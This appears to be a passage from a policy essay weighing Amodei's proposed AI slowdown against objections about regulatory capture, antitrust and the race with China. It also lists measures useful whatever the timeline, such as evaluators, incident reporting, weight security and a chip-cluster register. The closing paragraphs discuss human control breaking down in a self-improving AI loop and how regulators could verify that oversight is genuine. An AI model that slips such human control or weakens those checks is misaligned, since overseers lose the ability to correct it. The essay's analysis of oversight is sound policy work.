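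The complaint about incumbents comes from David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. Testing does cost a small company proportionally more. With invented numbers, a $10 million test adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but doubles the cost of one that took $10 million. A high computing threshold solves most of this problem by exempting the small company.

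Sacks's complaint is stronger against a slowdown. Companies that agree to develop products more slowly would normally be breaking antitrust law, and a waiver would let the leaders do it legally. But a limit on only the most advanced models lets other companies catch up, so it does not obviously favour the leaders. Amodei also opposes using federal law to weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause, though a company seeking protection would be expected to support that. Governments could reduce the remaining danger by setting the limits themselves.

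Sacks added that companies worried about their models could slow down without anyone's permission. They could, but each would expect to lose ground to less careful competitors. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in this way.

Trump objects that America would lose its lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that lead at about six months, which supports him to some extent, because a longer unilateral pause would put a Chinese company in front. Their estimate also suggests that a slowdown of a few months would do less harm than he implies. Amodei wants to protect the lead by tightening export controls on chips, which would slow China down as well.

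But Amodei's protection for America's lead makes the third step of his plan harder, because it is difficult to ask a rival for trust while denying it chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the slowdown as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that America give up its lead and that each side inspect the other. Their offer to China is more consistent, but an American president would find it much harder to accept. The incident hotline is a small sign that the two governments can cooperate when neither loses an advantage.

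### Measures that are useful whatever the date

Some measures would help in 2027 and still be worth having in 2037. For these, the break-even rule doesn't depend on the chance of early arrival, and a measure is worth taking whenever the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost.

- Outside evaluators inside the leading companies could start within weeks, and in ten years they would have a long record to learn from. They need access to unreleased models, or they will miss the period when AI research speeds up.
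- Prompt reporting of serious incidents helps people notice failures while they are small. Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own.
- Protecting model weights from theft prevents a careful company's work from ending up with a careless one. It is also a condition for any slowdown, since a thief would not be bound by it.
- Repairing essential software and screening DNA orders reduces harm from human criminals too, so the money is not wasted if AI progress stalls.
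- A register of large chip clusters would be useful to a testing agency, which has to know who can train a large model, and would save months if governments ever wanted a treaty.

*Radical Optionality*, also on LawAI's website, recommends measures like the register. Its supporters think transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, but that nobody can say what abilities or risks it will bring. They would therefore build the government's capacity to respond before deciding what the response should be. This requires much less than a treaty, but the capacity is only useful if officials are willing to use it when it is needed.

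There is also some agreement on limiting AI that improves itself without people. Narayanan thinks human control could break down in such a closed loop, and calls it a better target for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, worries that fear of self-improvement will lead to bans on useful research, but supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. Amodei's speed limits have the same aim. The three disagree about how soon such a loop is likely, so their agreement does not depend on a forecast.

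A law would have to define the loop, even though the work passes to AI gradually. Ball wants people to be in control "not just in name but in actual fact", which rules out a manager who approves thousands of AI decisions a day without understanding them. A regulator could ask companies to show that named employees can explain each major change to a model's training and have the time and authority to reject it. It could then check with the evaluators how often those employees reject changes.
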